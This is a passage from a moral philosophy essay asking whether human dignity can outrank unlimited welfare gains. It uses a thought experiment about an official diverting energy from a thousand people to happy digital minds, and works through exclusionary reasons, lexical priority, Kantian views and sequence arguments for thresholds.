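3. The promise also gives her a second-order reason, which is a reason about what reasons to act on. It tells her not to break the promise for the sake of her own enjoyment. Raz calls this an exclusionary reason.
4. Ann decides on the basis of the reasons that are left. These favour helping Ben, even if her enjoyment would have outweighed everything on his side.

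Raz calls the combination of a first-order reason and an exclusionary reason a "protected reason", and he thinks that many obligations have this structure. Heuer says that the exclusionary reason wins, but "not on strength". Ann's promise still binds her even if the film is twice as good as she expected. She may be justified in breaking it if an elderly relative urgently needs her help, because the promise does not exclude that reason. Even a quite weak obligation can therefore hold no matter how much fun someone would have by breaking it.

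If dignity gives the official a protected reason not to kill, and the happiness of others is among the excluded reasons, then *w* has no bearing on the decision, and the killing is forbidden whether *w* is one or a billion. A defender of this view does not have to say that a life has infinite value or that it is incomparable with happiness.

### Does the excluded gain still count?

Raz thinks that excluded reasons remain reasons. Ann should not break her promise because of them, but they still help to determine what she has most reason to do. So "ought" has two senses. In the first, Ann ought to do what her first-order reasons favour overall, which is to see the film. In the second, she ought not to break her promise for an excluded reason.

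This leaves a gap, which Heuer illustrates with Sophie, a doctor who is obligated to carry out several tests before an operation and forgets one. Sophie has violated her obligation, but not for an excluded reason, because forgetting is not acting for a reason. An official who killed the thousand by carelessly pressing the wrong switch would be in the same position.

Heuer closes the gap by considering someone who knows all their reasons and deliberates correctly. This person cannot use excluded reasons to justify breaking an obligation, so they must decide on the balance of the other reasons. That gives a third "ought", which Sophie and the careless official both violate. But Heuer keeps the first "ought", because it explains why people feel a lingering conflict when they keep a costly promise and why Raz regards some mistakes as lucky. If *w* is high and the first-order weight against killing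 is only finite, the accidental death of a thousand people might then be lucky in one respect, which few defenders of dignity will want to accept.

Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* argues that exclusion is about justification, not motivation. If I promise to pick you up at the airport, the promise concerns what I ought to do, not what ought to motivate me. Besides, people cannot simply choose the reasons for which they act. Adams compares exclusion to the rule in American criminal trials against evidence that the police obtained illegally. A jury has to ignore a confession obtained this way, even if it is reliable, because the rule disqualifies it from counting towards the verdict, not because better evidence outweighs it.

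Adams's account suits dignity better. A vegetarian's commitment disqualifies the taste of a hamburger as a reason to eat it, so making the burger tastier changes nothing, but a friend who eats meat can still order it for its taste. Similarly, the happiness of digital minds would not count in favour of killing the thousand, but it could still be an excellent reason to build another power station. Nobody would have to think, as the careless official must on Raz's account, that the killing was in any sense what the official ought to have done.

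### What fixes the scope?

How useful an exclusionary reason is depends on its scope, the set of reasons it excludes. Raz says little about scope, beyond suggesting that obligations exclude reasons that depend on one's own inclinations or preferences. That covers Ann's wish to see the film but not the happiness of 120,000 other beings.

Heuer doubts that the scope is limited in this way. For example, a bus driver should not stop outside a passenger's house just because it would suit the passenger, even though that reason is not the driver's own preference. She thinks the scope may vary with the kind of obligation. A promise assures Ben that his interests will prevail over Ann's, which explains why it excludes her enjoyment. More generally, she suggests that people may have an obligation because it is good that they have it, and that the value of having it may also determine what it excludes.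 She thinks this approach is broadly right but needs much more work.

Humans clearly benefit from a protection that no gain can override. But if that protection excludes the happiness of digital minds, the minds lose everything they would have gained without it, and the loss grows with *w*. If we judge the protection by adding up its benefits and harms, a high enough *w* will make it bad, and the size of the gain will matter after all. A defender of dignity therefore has to explain the protection's scope in some other way.

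According to Adams, the kind of choice being made explains why some considerations are excluded. A decision about whom to hire for a public job is fair only if it excludes the applicants' religion. Friendship excludes mere inconvenience as a reason for not visiting a sick friend. We can say something similar about treating people as irreplaceable. An official who asks how much happiness would replace the thousand, and is ready to kill them if the answer is high enough, already treats them as replaceable, even if the answer turns out to be too low. The nature of dignity therefore excludes the benefits of killing them as a reason to do it.

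This suggests how dignity could exclude digital welfare without excluding every welfare reason. Excluding it merely for being digital would be arbitrary, because the official could still kill the thousand to make other humans happier, which would equally treat the thousand as replaceable. More plausibly, happiness obtained by killing people does not count in favour of killing them, whoever enjoys it. Welfare would still count in other decisions, including how to divide energy that nobody needs to live.

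The official who takes only the surplus can therefore weigh lost holidays against digital happiness in the ordinary way. Nobody is treating the thousand as replaceable, so nothing is excluded, and if the official ought to produce the most welfare, a high enough *w* can make the transfer obligatory. Killing the thousand is forbidden, but cutting off the energy they need is harder to classify. An official who does it because the energy would produce more happiness elsewhere seems to be treating them as replaceable. But any government has to decide how much to spend on keeping people alive, which requires considering what else the resources could do. The defender needs a way to decide which description applies, and the idea of exclusion does not provide one.

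Who has an exclusionary reason depends on its source. A promise binds the person who made it, and an order binds those under the relevant authority. Heuer also recognizes obligations we have to everyone, such as respecting their rights. If dignity is the source of such an obligation, the obligation binds every official, including one who has never taken part in a practice of treating humans as beyond price.

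### When an excluded reason becomes too important

Exclusion may also have a limit. Military orders normally exclude a soldier's own view that a mission is too dangerous for civilians, but they do not oblige the soldier to commit an atrocity. Adams explains that an excluded reason can be strong enough to outweigh the importance of choosing as a soldier. A soldier who refuses to commit an atrocity has decided that avoiding it matters more than being a good soldier.

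This explains why a soldier should disobey an order to kill the thousand, but an advocate for the digital minds can use the same reasoning. If *w* is high enough, perhaps their happiness matters more than choosing as someone who respects human dignity. The gain would then be irrelevant only below a certain size, and a gain that can grow without limit would eventually exceed that size.

A defender of dignity can reply that respecting persons, unlike soldiering, is not a role people can step out of when something more important comes up. That may be true, but the reply amounts to saying that no gain in happiness is ever important enough to justify failing to respect a person. A defender who says this no longer refuses to rank dignity and welfare, because they have ranked dignity first.

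## Strict lexical priority: any loss of dignity outranks any gain in welfare

Giving dignity lexical priority over welfare means ranking dignity first, however large the gain in welfare. Unlike incomparability, lexical priority leaves no options unranked. On this view, killing the thousand people is worse than refusing to kill them, however happy the digital minds would be.

Griffin called this relation trumping. In his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, even a tiny amount of the higher value outranks any amount of the lower one. Arrhenius (2015), in *Value Superiority*, calls it strong superiority. Griffin doubted that many values trump others. However much people prize their independence, for example, most would give up a tiny part of it to escape great pain. He found it more plausible that some values stand in a weaker relation he called discontinuity, in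 which enough of one value outranks any amount of another.

### Outcomes as pairs of numbers

We can write each outcome as a pair of numbers. The first counts losses of dignity, with a minus sign, and the second gives the change in welfare. The outcome with the larger first number ranks higher, and we compare the second numbers only if the first are equal. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

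Suppose *w*, the welfare in one mind-year, is 1,000 units. Killing the thousand people produces 120,000,000 units of digital welfare and destroys 40,000 units of human welfare. Killing one of them frees enough energy for 120 mind-years. The official's options then rank as follows, from best to worst.

| Option | Dignity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Kill one person for the energy | −1 | 119,960 |
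| Kill the thousand for the energy | −1,000 | 119,960,000 |
| Kill the thousand and waste the energy | −1,000 | −40,000 |

Raising *w* increases the welfare in the second and third rows but never moves either above the first. Refusing is better than killing at every value of *w*, so optimization, maximization and comparativism all forbid the killing.

A single sum cannot produce this ranking if every unit of welfare adds the same amount to the total. If a loss of dignity subtracts a finite amount, a high enough *w* will outweigh it, as in the utilitarian calculation.

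Making that amount infinite does not help, because the last three options would then all have a value of minus infinity. The sum would not show that killing one person is better than killing a thousand, or that killing people and wasting the energy is worse than killing them and using it. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses pairs to avoid this kind of problem. In his main example, preserving a life has priority over preventing any number of mild headaches. He thinks this priority can mean that headaches matter morally only when no lives are at stake, without a death having to be infinitely worse than a headache.

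There are two ways to get this ranking while still measuring value with a single number. One is to count each additional happy year for less than the one before. Knutsson (2016), in an introduction to lexical views, describes proposals on which the total value of some good approaches a limit, say 100, as the amount of it grows. If one loss of dignity subtracts 100, no amount of happiness makes up for it. But the billionth happy year then adds almost nothing to the value of the world, although the mind that lives it enjoys it as much as any other mind enjoys its own.

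The other way keeps the units constant and uses a different kind of number. Mathematicians have constructed number systems that contain an infinite number *I*, which is larger than every whole number but still obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Killing one person then has the value −*I* + 119,960, and killing the thousand has the value −1,000 × *I* + 119,960,000, which is lower. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg 2009) proves that, under certain assumptions, such numbers can represent the same preferences as ordered lists. Lexical priority is therefore coherent, and the case against it has to be a moral one.

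### Sin, pleasure and liberty

Knutsson traces lexical views back at least to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century, and W. D. Ross held in 1930 that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure. A notorious example comes from the Victorian theologian John Henry Newman. Mills (2020), in *It is Better for Sun and Moon to Drop from Heaven*, quotes his claim that, according to the Catholic Church, it would be better for millions of people to starve "in extremest agony" than for one soul to commit a single venial (minor) sin. Newman's examples of such sins are telling one deliberate lie and stealing a farthing.

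John Stuart Mill distinguished higher pleasures, such as those of the intellect, from bodily ones. Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that, on the standard reading, Mill thought higher pleasures are better than any quantity of lower ones. This would not protect the thousand, since digital minds might enjoy poetry and mathematics more than any human does. Mill's test for a higher pleasure is also limited, because it requires only that people who know both pleasures be unwilling to give up the higher one for any quantity of the lower "which their nature is capable of". A digital mind might be capable of far more of the lower pleasure than they are.

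John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) comes closer to what a defender of dignity wants. Rawls gives basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, lexical priority over economic gains, so a government may restrict them only for the sake of liberty. But he thought a lexical order cannot in general be strictly correct, and he applied this one only to societies prosperous enough for people to make real use of their liberties.

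### Is there an argument for the ranking?

Kant wrote that dignity is "infinitely far above all price". Walden (2023) gives a short argument in *Great Beyond All Comparison* that persons have infinite value.

1. Every person is at least as valuable as any possible thing.
2. For any finite value, there could be a thing that is more valuable.
3. So the value of a person is not finite.

If a person had finite value, the second premise would allow something to be worth more than the person, which the first premise rules out. Walden then argues that the value of persons lies beyond even the infinite numbers and so cannot be compared with anything. The first three lines of the argument are enough for lexical priority.

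Walden uses "thing" to mean something that is valuable only because of its relation to persons, who may want it or find it useful. This definition supports the first premise. He thinks nothing can be worth more than whatever gives it its value. A muffin, for example, cannot be worth more than the pleasure and nourishment it provides. So if things get all their value from persons, no thing is worth more than persons.

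This is a good argument for ranking persons above muffins, but it doesn't obviously apply to happiness. Perhaps a happy year is valuable only because whoever lives it is valuable. The happiness of digital minds would then get its value from those minds, not from the thousand humans. So the argument would show that digital happiness is never worth more than the digital minds themselves, but leave open whether it is worth more than a thousand human lives. A defender of lexical priority may have to rely on the judgment that killing people for the sake of others' happiness is wrong however much happiness results. Many people share that judgment, but it is the conclusion in dispute.

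### Welfare only breaks ties

If dignity has lexical priority, welfare matters only when two options are exactly equal in dignity. Suppose an official can save a million people from a day of agony, but only by addressing one citizen by number instead of by name. If being called by a number is a loss of dignity, however slight, the official must let the million suffer. Newman accepted a similar conclusion about stealing a farthing, but few defenders of dignity would accept this one.

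They can avoid it by defining "loss of dignity" more narrowly, so that people lose dignity only when someone intentionally kills, enslaves or tortures them. On a broad definition, people lose it whenever someone overrides their wishes to benefit others. To evaluate the official's three options under each definition, suppose that a year without travel or warm houses lowers the welfare of each of the thousand people by a fifth of a good year, or 200 units in total. Suppose too that the official ought to choose the better option.

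| Option | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Killing the thousand | Forbidden at every *w* | Forbidden at every *w* |
| Cutting off the energy they need | Required once *w* exceeds 1/3 | Forbidden at every *w* |
| Taking only their surplus | Required once *w* exceeds 1/600 | Forbidden at every *w* |

Both definitions have results that a defender of dignity does not want. Under the narrow definition, the people who die when the official cuts off their energy have no more protection than a utilitarian would give them, because the official does not intend their deaths. The broad definition protects these people, but it gives their holidays equally strong protection.

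A better, intermediate definition is that people lose dignity when someone kills them, or takes away what they need to live, so that others can gain. Strict priority then forbids killing the thousand or cutting off their energy, whatever the value of *w*, but requires taking the surplus once *w* is high enough.

But this definition has to distinguish taking away what people need from failing to provide it. If failing to provide it also counts as a loss of dignity, a government must spend everything it has on keeping one more patient alive before it spends anything on making people happier. If it doesn't count, whether the thousand are protected depends once more on who owned the energy. Lexical priority makes this distinction very important, because a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh the thousand deaths unless they count as a loss of dignity.

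Rawls faced a similar choice and gave priority to a list of basic liberties, not to liberty in general. A law against parking outside a hospital therefore does not have to pass the same test as a law against criticizing the government. A defender of dignity could also list the protected interests, but the list would still need a rationale. It could not be that these losses reduce people's welfare the most, because a sufficiently long and painful illness may reduce welfare more than a brief period of slavery.

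The ranking also has extreme implications in the other direction. Suppose a government could prevent one murder by taking every comfort from eight billion people for a century. If each person lost the equivalent of a fifth of a good year annually, the total loss would be 160 billion good years. On the intermediate definition, losing comforts is only a loss of welfare, so the murder is worse and the government must take the comforts away. Humans may be reassured that the ranking puts dignity above the happiness of digital minds, but it also puts preventing a single murder above everything that makes human life pleasant.

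### If digital minds have dignity too

So far, only the digital minds' welfare has counted, and refusing the trade has not threatened their existence. Now suppose that they can reason and make moral choices, and that they will cease to exist without the energy. The official must choose between a thousand humans and 120,000 digital persons, and the answer depends on whether dignity adds up across persons.

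In *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources*, Kerstein (2024) describes two views of the worth of persons while discussing who should get a ventilator in a pandemic. On what he calls the orthodox Kantian view, persons have "incomparable worth", so five persons are worth neither more nor less than one. On his own, less orthodox view, they have "preeminent value", so no number of cats, for example, could be worth as much as one person, but twenty persons can be worth more than one.

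The orthodox view is hard to express as pairs of numbers for dignity and welfare. If it means that losing the thousand humans and losing the 120,000 digital persons are equally bad, the dignity numbers tie and welfare decides. The happier group then gets the energy, but dignity was supposed to prevent that sort of reasoning. On the same reading, killing a thousand people for their energy is better than killing one person for less energy, because the losses of dignity tie and the welfare gain is larger.

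If the orthodox view instead means that the two losses cannot be compared, the ranking does not order them. The official again faces incommensurable options, and may choose either group or neither, depending on the rule of choice.

On Kerstein's own view, how many persons die matters. Letting the humans die has a first number of −1,000 and letting the digital persons die has one of −120,000, so the official must give the energy to the digital persons. Their happiness makes no difference, so they would get the energy even if their lives were barely worth living. Since digital minds are easy to copy, they would usually be the larger group.

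Kerstein defines a person by capacities, including self-awareness and the ability to pursue ends and act on moral imperatives. None of these requires a biological body. He also thinks one way to respect the worth of persons is to preserve them for longer. This explains why a hospital may treat a 13-year-old with decades to live before a 60-year-old with only a few years. By the same reasoning, a digital person who could run for thousands of years would come before the 13-year-old, other things being equal.

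Kerstein has some defences against the worst results. He gives even higher priority to a ban on using people merely as means, and he allows that failing to respect someone's dignity may sometimes be right, all things considered. But it isn't clear that the ban covers the killing of the thousand, because the official wants only their energy and has no use for the people themselves.

The first number in the pair should count losses, not the number of persons who exist. If it went up whenever a new person came into existence, an official could make up for killing a thousand people by creating 1,001 copies of a digital person. Persons would then be replaceable by other persons, as in Nozick's example of the painless killing.

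### Cummiskey's Kantian consequentialism

David Cummiskey's *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) argues that Kant's own premises lead to a two-level ranking, with rational nature above happiness, and that we ought to promote both as well as we can. Most Kantians would object that respecting people is not a matter of counting them. Gluchman (2018) reconstructs Cummiskey's argument in detail in *Kant and Consequentialism*.

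1. In choosing my ends, I treat my capacity for rational choice as a source of value.
2. Other people have the same capacity, so I must regard them as sources of value too, and equally important ones.
3. I therefore have a duty to promote what rational beings need in order to live and choose freely, and then to promote their happiness.
4. Since all persons matter equally, I should save more of them when I can, even if this means sacrificing some.

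Cummiskey insists that nobody may sacrifice some people's lives or liberty merely to increase total happiness. He would therefore forbid the official to kill the thousand for 120,000 happy years, whatever the value of *w*. But his principle would in theory require the official to kill them if this were the only way to save 120,000 digital persons. His own example is a long war in which an attack on a city would kill innocent people but save many more.

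Kant would object to the last step. He distinguished perfect duties, such as the duty not to kill, from imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, and held that a person may not violate a perfect duty to fulfil an imperfect one. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, replies that this priority "is exactly what needs to be shown and not just assumed". He also denies that the official would be using the victims merely as means. In his view, Kant forbids using people for ends that only some of us happen to have, while protecting rational beings is an end that everyone has reason to share.

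Gluchman complains that Cummiskey contradicts the priority he gives to protecting rational nature by allowing the sacrifice of innocent people. I don't think this is a contradiction, because Cummiskey gives protecting rational nature priority over happiness, and that doesn't forbid sacrificing some rational beings to save more of them.

Christine Korsgaard objects at a deeper level, rejecting the assumption, common among consequentialists, that the purpose of an action is to bring something about. On that assumption, a prohibition looks puzzling whenever breaking it would bring about more good. Korsgaard thinks that an action consists of an act done for a purpose, and that it is justified if doing that act for that purpose makes sense as a reason. Some actions may fail this test, whatever they would produce.

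Cummiskey grants that consequentialism is then no longer the default, but argues that Korsgaard has not ruled it out. A principle passes Kant's test if I could will that everyone act on it. Cummiskey thinks I could will that everyone promote the good, since more good would result if they did.

That reply shows that a Kantian may be able to accept consequentialism, but not that they have to. The doubtful step is the third, from valuing persons to promoting them. People who value their friends don't conclude that they should betray one friend to gain two. Someone could similarly value persons by refusing to kill them, without trying to maximize how many survive. But a defender of dignity who says this is no longer ranking outcomes by how much dignity they preserve.

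### Killing some to prevent more killings

The ranking also has trouble when everyone involved is human. Suppose five other officials are each about to kill a thousand people for their energy, and our official can stop them only by killing a different thousand. Refusing leads to 5,000 violations of dignity and killing leads to 1,000, so a ranking that always prefers fewer violations requires the official to kill.

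Most people who believe in strict moral prohibitions would reject this. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* explains that commonsense morality forbids you to break a promise even to prevent two or more other people from each breaking one. Newman's claim has the same problem if we read it only as a ranking of outcomes, because it would then be right to steal one farthing to stop two thieves from each stealing one.

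A natural solution is to count only the official's own violations. Huemer points out that lexical priority can hold between reasons for action as well as between goods. On this version, the official's reason not to kill anyone outranks any reason to make others happy. If the official refuses, the first number in the official's pair is zero, whatever the other five do. This version also removes the duty to take away everyone's comforts to prevent a murder that somebody else would commit.

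Counting only the official's own killings does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the official has already set up an automatic system that will kill 5,000 people tomorrow, and can stop it only by killing a thousand today. All of these killings would be the official's own, so the ranking still favours killing the thousand. We could narrow the rule again to count only what the official does today, which would forbid killing the thousand. But the amount of dignity at stake cannot explain that restriction, because each of the 5,000 has as much dignity as each of the thousand, and killing them tomorrow would violate it just as badly.

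## Thresholds of dignity and the arguments from gradual sequences

If calling a citizen by number causes any loss of dignity, strict priority forbids an official to do it even to spare a million people a day of agony. Griffin's weaker relation, discontinuity, avoids this result because it requires only that *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another. A defender of dignity could then say that, at every value of *w*, killing a thousand people is worse than refusing, and still allow a large gain in welfare to justify a slight loss of dignity.

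Griffin found it plausible that fifty years of a person's life with close relationships, an appreciation of beauty and the chance to accomplish something outrank any number of years barely worth living. It doesn't follow that a single afternoon of the better life outranks them too.

### How much is enough?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define two kinds of superiority, where *A* and *B* are good things of different kinds.

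- *A* is strongly superior to *B* if one *A* is better than any number of *B*s.
- *A* is weakly superior to *B* if there is some number *m* such that *m* *A*s are better than any number of *B*s.

Strong superiority is lexical priority, and weak superiority is Griffin's discontinuity. Anything strongly superior is also weakly superior, with *m* equal to 1. If *A* is sparing one person's life and *B* is one unit of welfare for a digital mind, then *A* is strongly superior to *B* under strict priority. Someone who thinks it takes at least 100 lives to outrank every gain in welfare believes only that *A* is weakly superior to *B*.

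Suppose no gain can justify killing 100 or more people, but a large enough gain can justify killing fewer. If we judge each decision separately, an official could justify killing a thousand people by dividing them into eleven groups of at most 91, with a large enough gain for each group. To prevent this, we have to count all the killings together. But then the hundredth person has a protection that the first 99 lack, even though all 100 have the same dignity. Some gain makes killing 99 people no worse than killing nobody, and killing nobody is better than killing 100 people for any gain. So killing 99 people for that gain is better than killing 100 for any gain, and no additional gain can justify killing the hundredth person.

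It seems more natural for the threshold to depend on how grave a loss is. Killing someone for their energy would be above it, and calling someone by a number would be below it. The usual objection to such a threshold is that many small steps connect the two cases.

### Small steps from killing to a slight

In *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, Knutsson (2021) sketches a sequence from torture, through diseases and severe headaches, to a mild headache. A sequence for dignity might begin with an official who kills someone for their energy. In the next case the official holds someone captive for life, and in each later case for slightly less time, down to a few minutes. In the last case the official calls someone by number. The argument against a threshold, which resembles Parfit's continuum argument about populations, has four steps.

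1. Each loss is no worse than a large enough number of the next, slightly smaller loss.
2. So one killing is no worse than some enormous number of slights.
3. A large enough gain in welfare can outweigh any number of slights.
4. So a large enough gain can outweigh a killing.

Suppose thirty steps lead from a killing down to a slight, and at each step ten of the lesser loss are at least as bad as one of the greater. Then 10^30 slights are at least as bad as one killing. If a happy hour outweighs a slight, the official's 120,000 mind-years would outweigh a thousand killings once *w* reached about 10^24, and *w* has no upper limit.

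The sequence must reach the slight in a fixed number of steps. If we knew only that each loss has some smaller loss that can outweigh it, the steps might keep shrinking, as in Zeno's paradox, and never reach the slight. Broome finds what he calls the continuum fallacy in several such arguments, including one by Dale Dorsey that runs from the loss of a life to a headache.

The move from the first step to the second also needs support. In *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz identify three assumptions that together are sufficient for this move.

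- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, and *Y* is at least as good as *Z*, then *X* is at least as good as *Z*.
- Weak Independence: if *X* is at least as good as *Y*, then replacing *Y* with *X* in any larger whole makes the whole at least as good as it was.

The argument depends on Weak Independence because it involves replacing members of a group. Suppose ten lifelong captivities are as bad as a killing, and ten slightly shorter captivities are as bad as a lifelong one. To conclude that 100 of the shorter captivities are as bad as a killing, we have to replace each of the ten lifelong captivities in turn with ten shorter ones. Weak Independence guarantees that a replacement that is acceptable on its own is still acceptable when the other nine captivities are present.

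Given all three assumptions, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first member of a sequence is strongly superior to the last, some member must be strongly superior to the next. So a defender of strict priority who accepts the assumptions must reject the argument's first premise at some point in the sequence. They might have to claim, for example, that holding one person captive for ten years is worse than holding any number of people captive for ten years less a day. This is hard to believe, since each person's loss is almost the same in both cases.

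### Descending without a sharp break

Someone who rejects Weak Independence can avoid such a break. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) gives an example that we can adapt to killing. Suppose three killings are worse than any number of slights, but one killing is not. In the sequence of three killings, two killings, one killing and one slight, enough instances of each item are at least as bad as the item just before it, even though no number of slights is as bad as three killings. Two pairs of killings are worse than three killings, three single killings are worse than a pair, and enough slights are at least as bad as one killing.

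Vinding also describes a more realistic case, in which a person is tortured by three methods. Enough stubbed toes might be worse than any given period of torture by one method, but the unbearable suffering that all three cause together is worse than any number of stubbed toes.

The table adapts a deliberately artificial numerical example from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to losses of dignity. One killing has a badness of 5, one captivity 3 and one slight 2. Each further loss of the same kind adds half as much badness as the one before.

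| Loss | One | Two | Three | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | Less than 10 |
| Captivity | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | Less than 6 |
| Slight | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | Less than 4 |

If each additional loss of the same kind adds less to the total, it is possible that no number of slights is as bad as one killing, even though three slights are worse than a captivity and three captivities are worse than a killing. But the tenth killing then adds only about 0.01 to the total, so an official who has killed nine people has hardly any reason not to kill another. A defender could avoid this by applying the reduction only to lesser losses and counting every killing in full.

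A milder kind of break is unavoidable if the ranking is complete and transitive, even without Weak Independence. Suppose some number *m* of killings is worse than any number of slights, and take a loss in between, such as a year's captivity. Either *m* killings are also worse than any number of these captivities, or some number of captivities is at least as bad as *m* killings and therefore worse than any number of slights. Weak superiority therefore holds in one part of the sequence or the other. We can keep dividing that part in the same way until only two neighbouring losses are left. These are almost identical, but enough of the graver one must be worse than any number of the other.

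### Replacing people one at a time

Discontinuity looks easier to defend than strict priority because it makes a weaker claim. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) proves that this advantage disappears if we accept completeness, transitivity and Weak Independence. The proof can be applied to dignity.

1. Assume that sparing 100 people is better than any amount of welfare, but that sparing one person is not.
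2. By completeness, some amount of welfare is at least as good as sparing one person. Suppose it is a million units.
3. Start with the option of sparing all 100 people, and replace one of them with a million units. By Weak Independence, sparing 99 people and producing a million units is at least as good as sparing all 100.
4. Replace a second person in the same way. Sparing 98 people and producing two million units is at least as good as the previous option, so by transitivity it is at least as good as sparing all 100.
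5. After 100 replacements, the official spares nobody and produces 100 million units. By the same reasoning, this is at least as good as sparing all 100.
6. This contradicts the assumption that sparing 100 people is better than any amount of welfare.

The exact numbers don't matter. If a million units of welfare can match one person's dignity, 100 million can match the dignity of 100 people, and a billion can match the dignity of the official's thousand people. So a defender who accepts the three assumptions must hold either that no amount of welfare matches even one person's dignity, which is strict priority, or that enough welfare can match the dignity of any number of people.

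Cato also concludes that, under the same assumptions, if the first member of a sequence is even weakly superior to the last, some member must be strongly superior to the next. Someone who adopts a threshold to avoid the extreme implications of strict priority therefore faces the same sharp break.

### What happens to Griffin's proposal

Jensen (2007), in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion*, had already proved that weak superiority becomes strong superiority under Independence. This assumption adds a converse to Weak Independence: if replacing *Y* with *X* always leaves a whole at least as good, then *X* is at least as good as *Y*. Cato shows that the proof does not need the converse.

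Jensen's result is awkward for Griffin, who seems to have wanted both to sum values and to distinguish discontinuity from trumping. If the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, Independence holds and the distinction disappears. Griffin denied that discontinuity depends on the lesser value diminishing as it accumulates, and wrote that some values, "even remaining constant, cannot add up to some other value". That could be true of trumping, but not of a value that adds up to one unit of a higher value and never to a hundred, since a hundred times as much of it would add up to a hundred.

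Griffin wanted to avoid diminishing value, but giving up the idea that values add would not be enough if real numbers can represent the ranking. Jensen proves that the total value of the lesser good must then stay below some ceiling, so each further unit must eventually add almost nothing.

Without additive value, superiority is also weaker evidence of how important something is. Jensen points out that a thing can be weakly superior to something better than itself. Suppose someone's first party is worth 3 units and each further party is worth half as much as the last, while every good meal is worth 2. Three meals are then better than any number of parties, although one party is better than one meal. This does not show that meals belong to a higher order of value. Likewise, a ceiling on the value of digital happiness could make a thousand lives outrank any amount of it, but that would result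 from how we count happiness and have little to do with people's dignity.

### Can the value of one life depend on the others?

A defender who rejects Weak Independence to escape Cato's proof has to say that trading one person for a million units can be acceptable on its own but unacceptable when 99 others are also going to die. The other deaths do sometimes matter in this way, because killing 100 members of a small community may also destroy the community. But the thousand people need not belong to any community, and even if they did, this would be a reason to protect the group and would not explain why nobody may treat a single member as replaceable. If each person has a standing of their own, it is hard to see why the protection it gives should depend on how many others the official kills.

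The idea that value depends on the whole is more plausible within a single life. Vinding mentions a version of the threshold on which one person must suffer the torment continuously. Similarly, holding someone captive for ten years affects their life in a way that detaining 3,650 different people for a day each does not. An official might therefore be allowed to detain someone overnight for a great benefit, but never for decades.

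This kind of threshold does not make anyone's protection depend on what happens to other people, but it still has to start at some particular point. If ten years is the threshold, the last day of the tenth year matters more than any amount of happiness, while the first day does not. Killing a person cannot be divided into smaller acts that an official could carry out separately, so the defender still has to say whether one killing is above the threshold.

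### Gaps in the ranking

Cato suggests dropping completeness as another possible way to avoid the proof's conclusion. Sparing one person might then be incommensurable with every large gain, so no amount of welfare would be at least as good, and the second step of the proof would fail. Replacing people one at a time could produce a series of options, each incommensurable with the one before, that ends with something worse than the first. Chang uses parity in a similar way to answer Parfit.

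The drawback is that killing one person for a large gain would then be incommensurable with refusing rather than worse, so forbidding it would again require a further premise.

Allowing some losses to be incommensurable does not remove every break in the sequence. Suppose there is some number of killings that no number of slights is worse than. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove, using transitivity alone, that the same must be true of two neighbouring losses in the sequence. No number of the lesser loss is then worse than enough of the greater one, even though the two losses are almost equally bad and some amounts of them may be incommensurable.

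### Thresholds that are true to a degree

Another response is that the threshold is vague. This helps only a little on Broome's account of vagueness, because every way of making "worse" exact would still leave a break in the sequence.

Knutsson examines logics in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. He does not assume that moral terms are vague, and he leaves open what degrees of truth are. Whether the sequence argument is valid in these logics depends largely on how we restate transitivity. Suppose "*X* is at least as bad as *Y*" and "*Y* is at least as bad as *Z*" are each true to degree 0.8. The table shows how true "*X* is at least as bad as *Z*" must then be under three versions of transitivity.

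| How true the conclusion must be | In this example | Effect on the sequence argument |
|---|---|---|
| At least as true as the less true premise | 0.8 | Some member outranks its neighbour to at least the degree that the first outranks the last. |
| At least the product of the two degrees | 0.64 | There must be a fully true break if the first member fully outranks the last, but not otherwise. |
| At least their sum minus 1 | 0.6 | No fully true break need occur, even if the first member fully outranks the last. |

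One loss "outranks" another if enough of the first is worse than any number of the second, which is the discontinuity Griffin proposed. In one of Knutsson's examples, the first of three bad things outranks the third to degree 0.7, but each outranks the next only to degree 0.5. In a sequence of a hundred steps, the third version could make it fully true that killing outranks slights, although each loss outranks the next only to degree 0.01. The sharp break would then be spread across the whole sequence and no single step would be surprising, much as losing one hair makes it only slightly truer that a man is bald.

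Knutsson doubts the strongest versions of transitivity because, if two comparisons are each nearly false, the comparison that follows from them might be even closer to false. He thinks the product version may be acceptable if restricted to comparisons between different kinds of loss, and he considers it one of the more promising ways to make the sequence argument work. So this defence of thresholds is reasonable, but it may fail.

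Appealing to degrees of truth also gives an official little guidance. Suppose it is 0.5 true that enough ten-year captivities are worse than any number of slightly shorter ones, and the official can prevent either many ten-year captivities or a vastly larger number of slightly shorter ones. That degree of truth does not settle which to prevent. We would need another rule to determine which acts are required, optional or forbidden at each degree of truth, and that rule might have a sharp threshold of its own.

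### Accepting the break

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagreed about what their results show. Jensen reports that Arrhenius took them as an argument against superiority wherever small steps connect the higher good to the lower one, while Rabinowicz was willing to accept that something only slightly better can be weakly superior. In their later chapter, they suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of value. It is strange to think that enough pleasure of one intensity outranks any amount of slightly less intense pleasure. A break in the sequence is easier to accept if welfare consists of several goods, including achievements that a life can lack altogether.

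Griffin suggested that his own break might come where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, form deep relationships and accomplish anything beyond staying alive. A defender of dignity could place the break where a person can no longer direct their own life. Losing that control is a better basis for a line than a round number of years in captivity, but control also comes in degrees. Under Cato's assumptions, one person who falls just below the line would matter more than any number of people who stay just above it.

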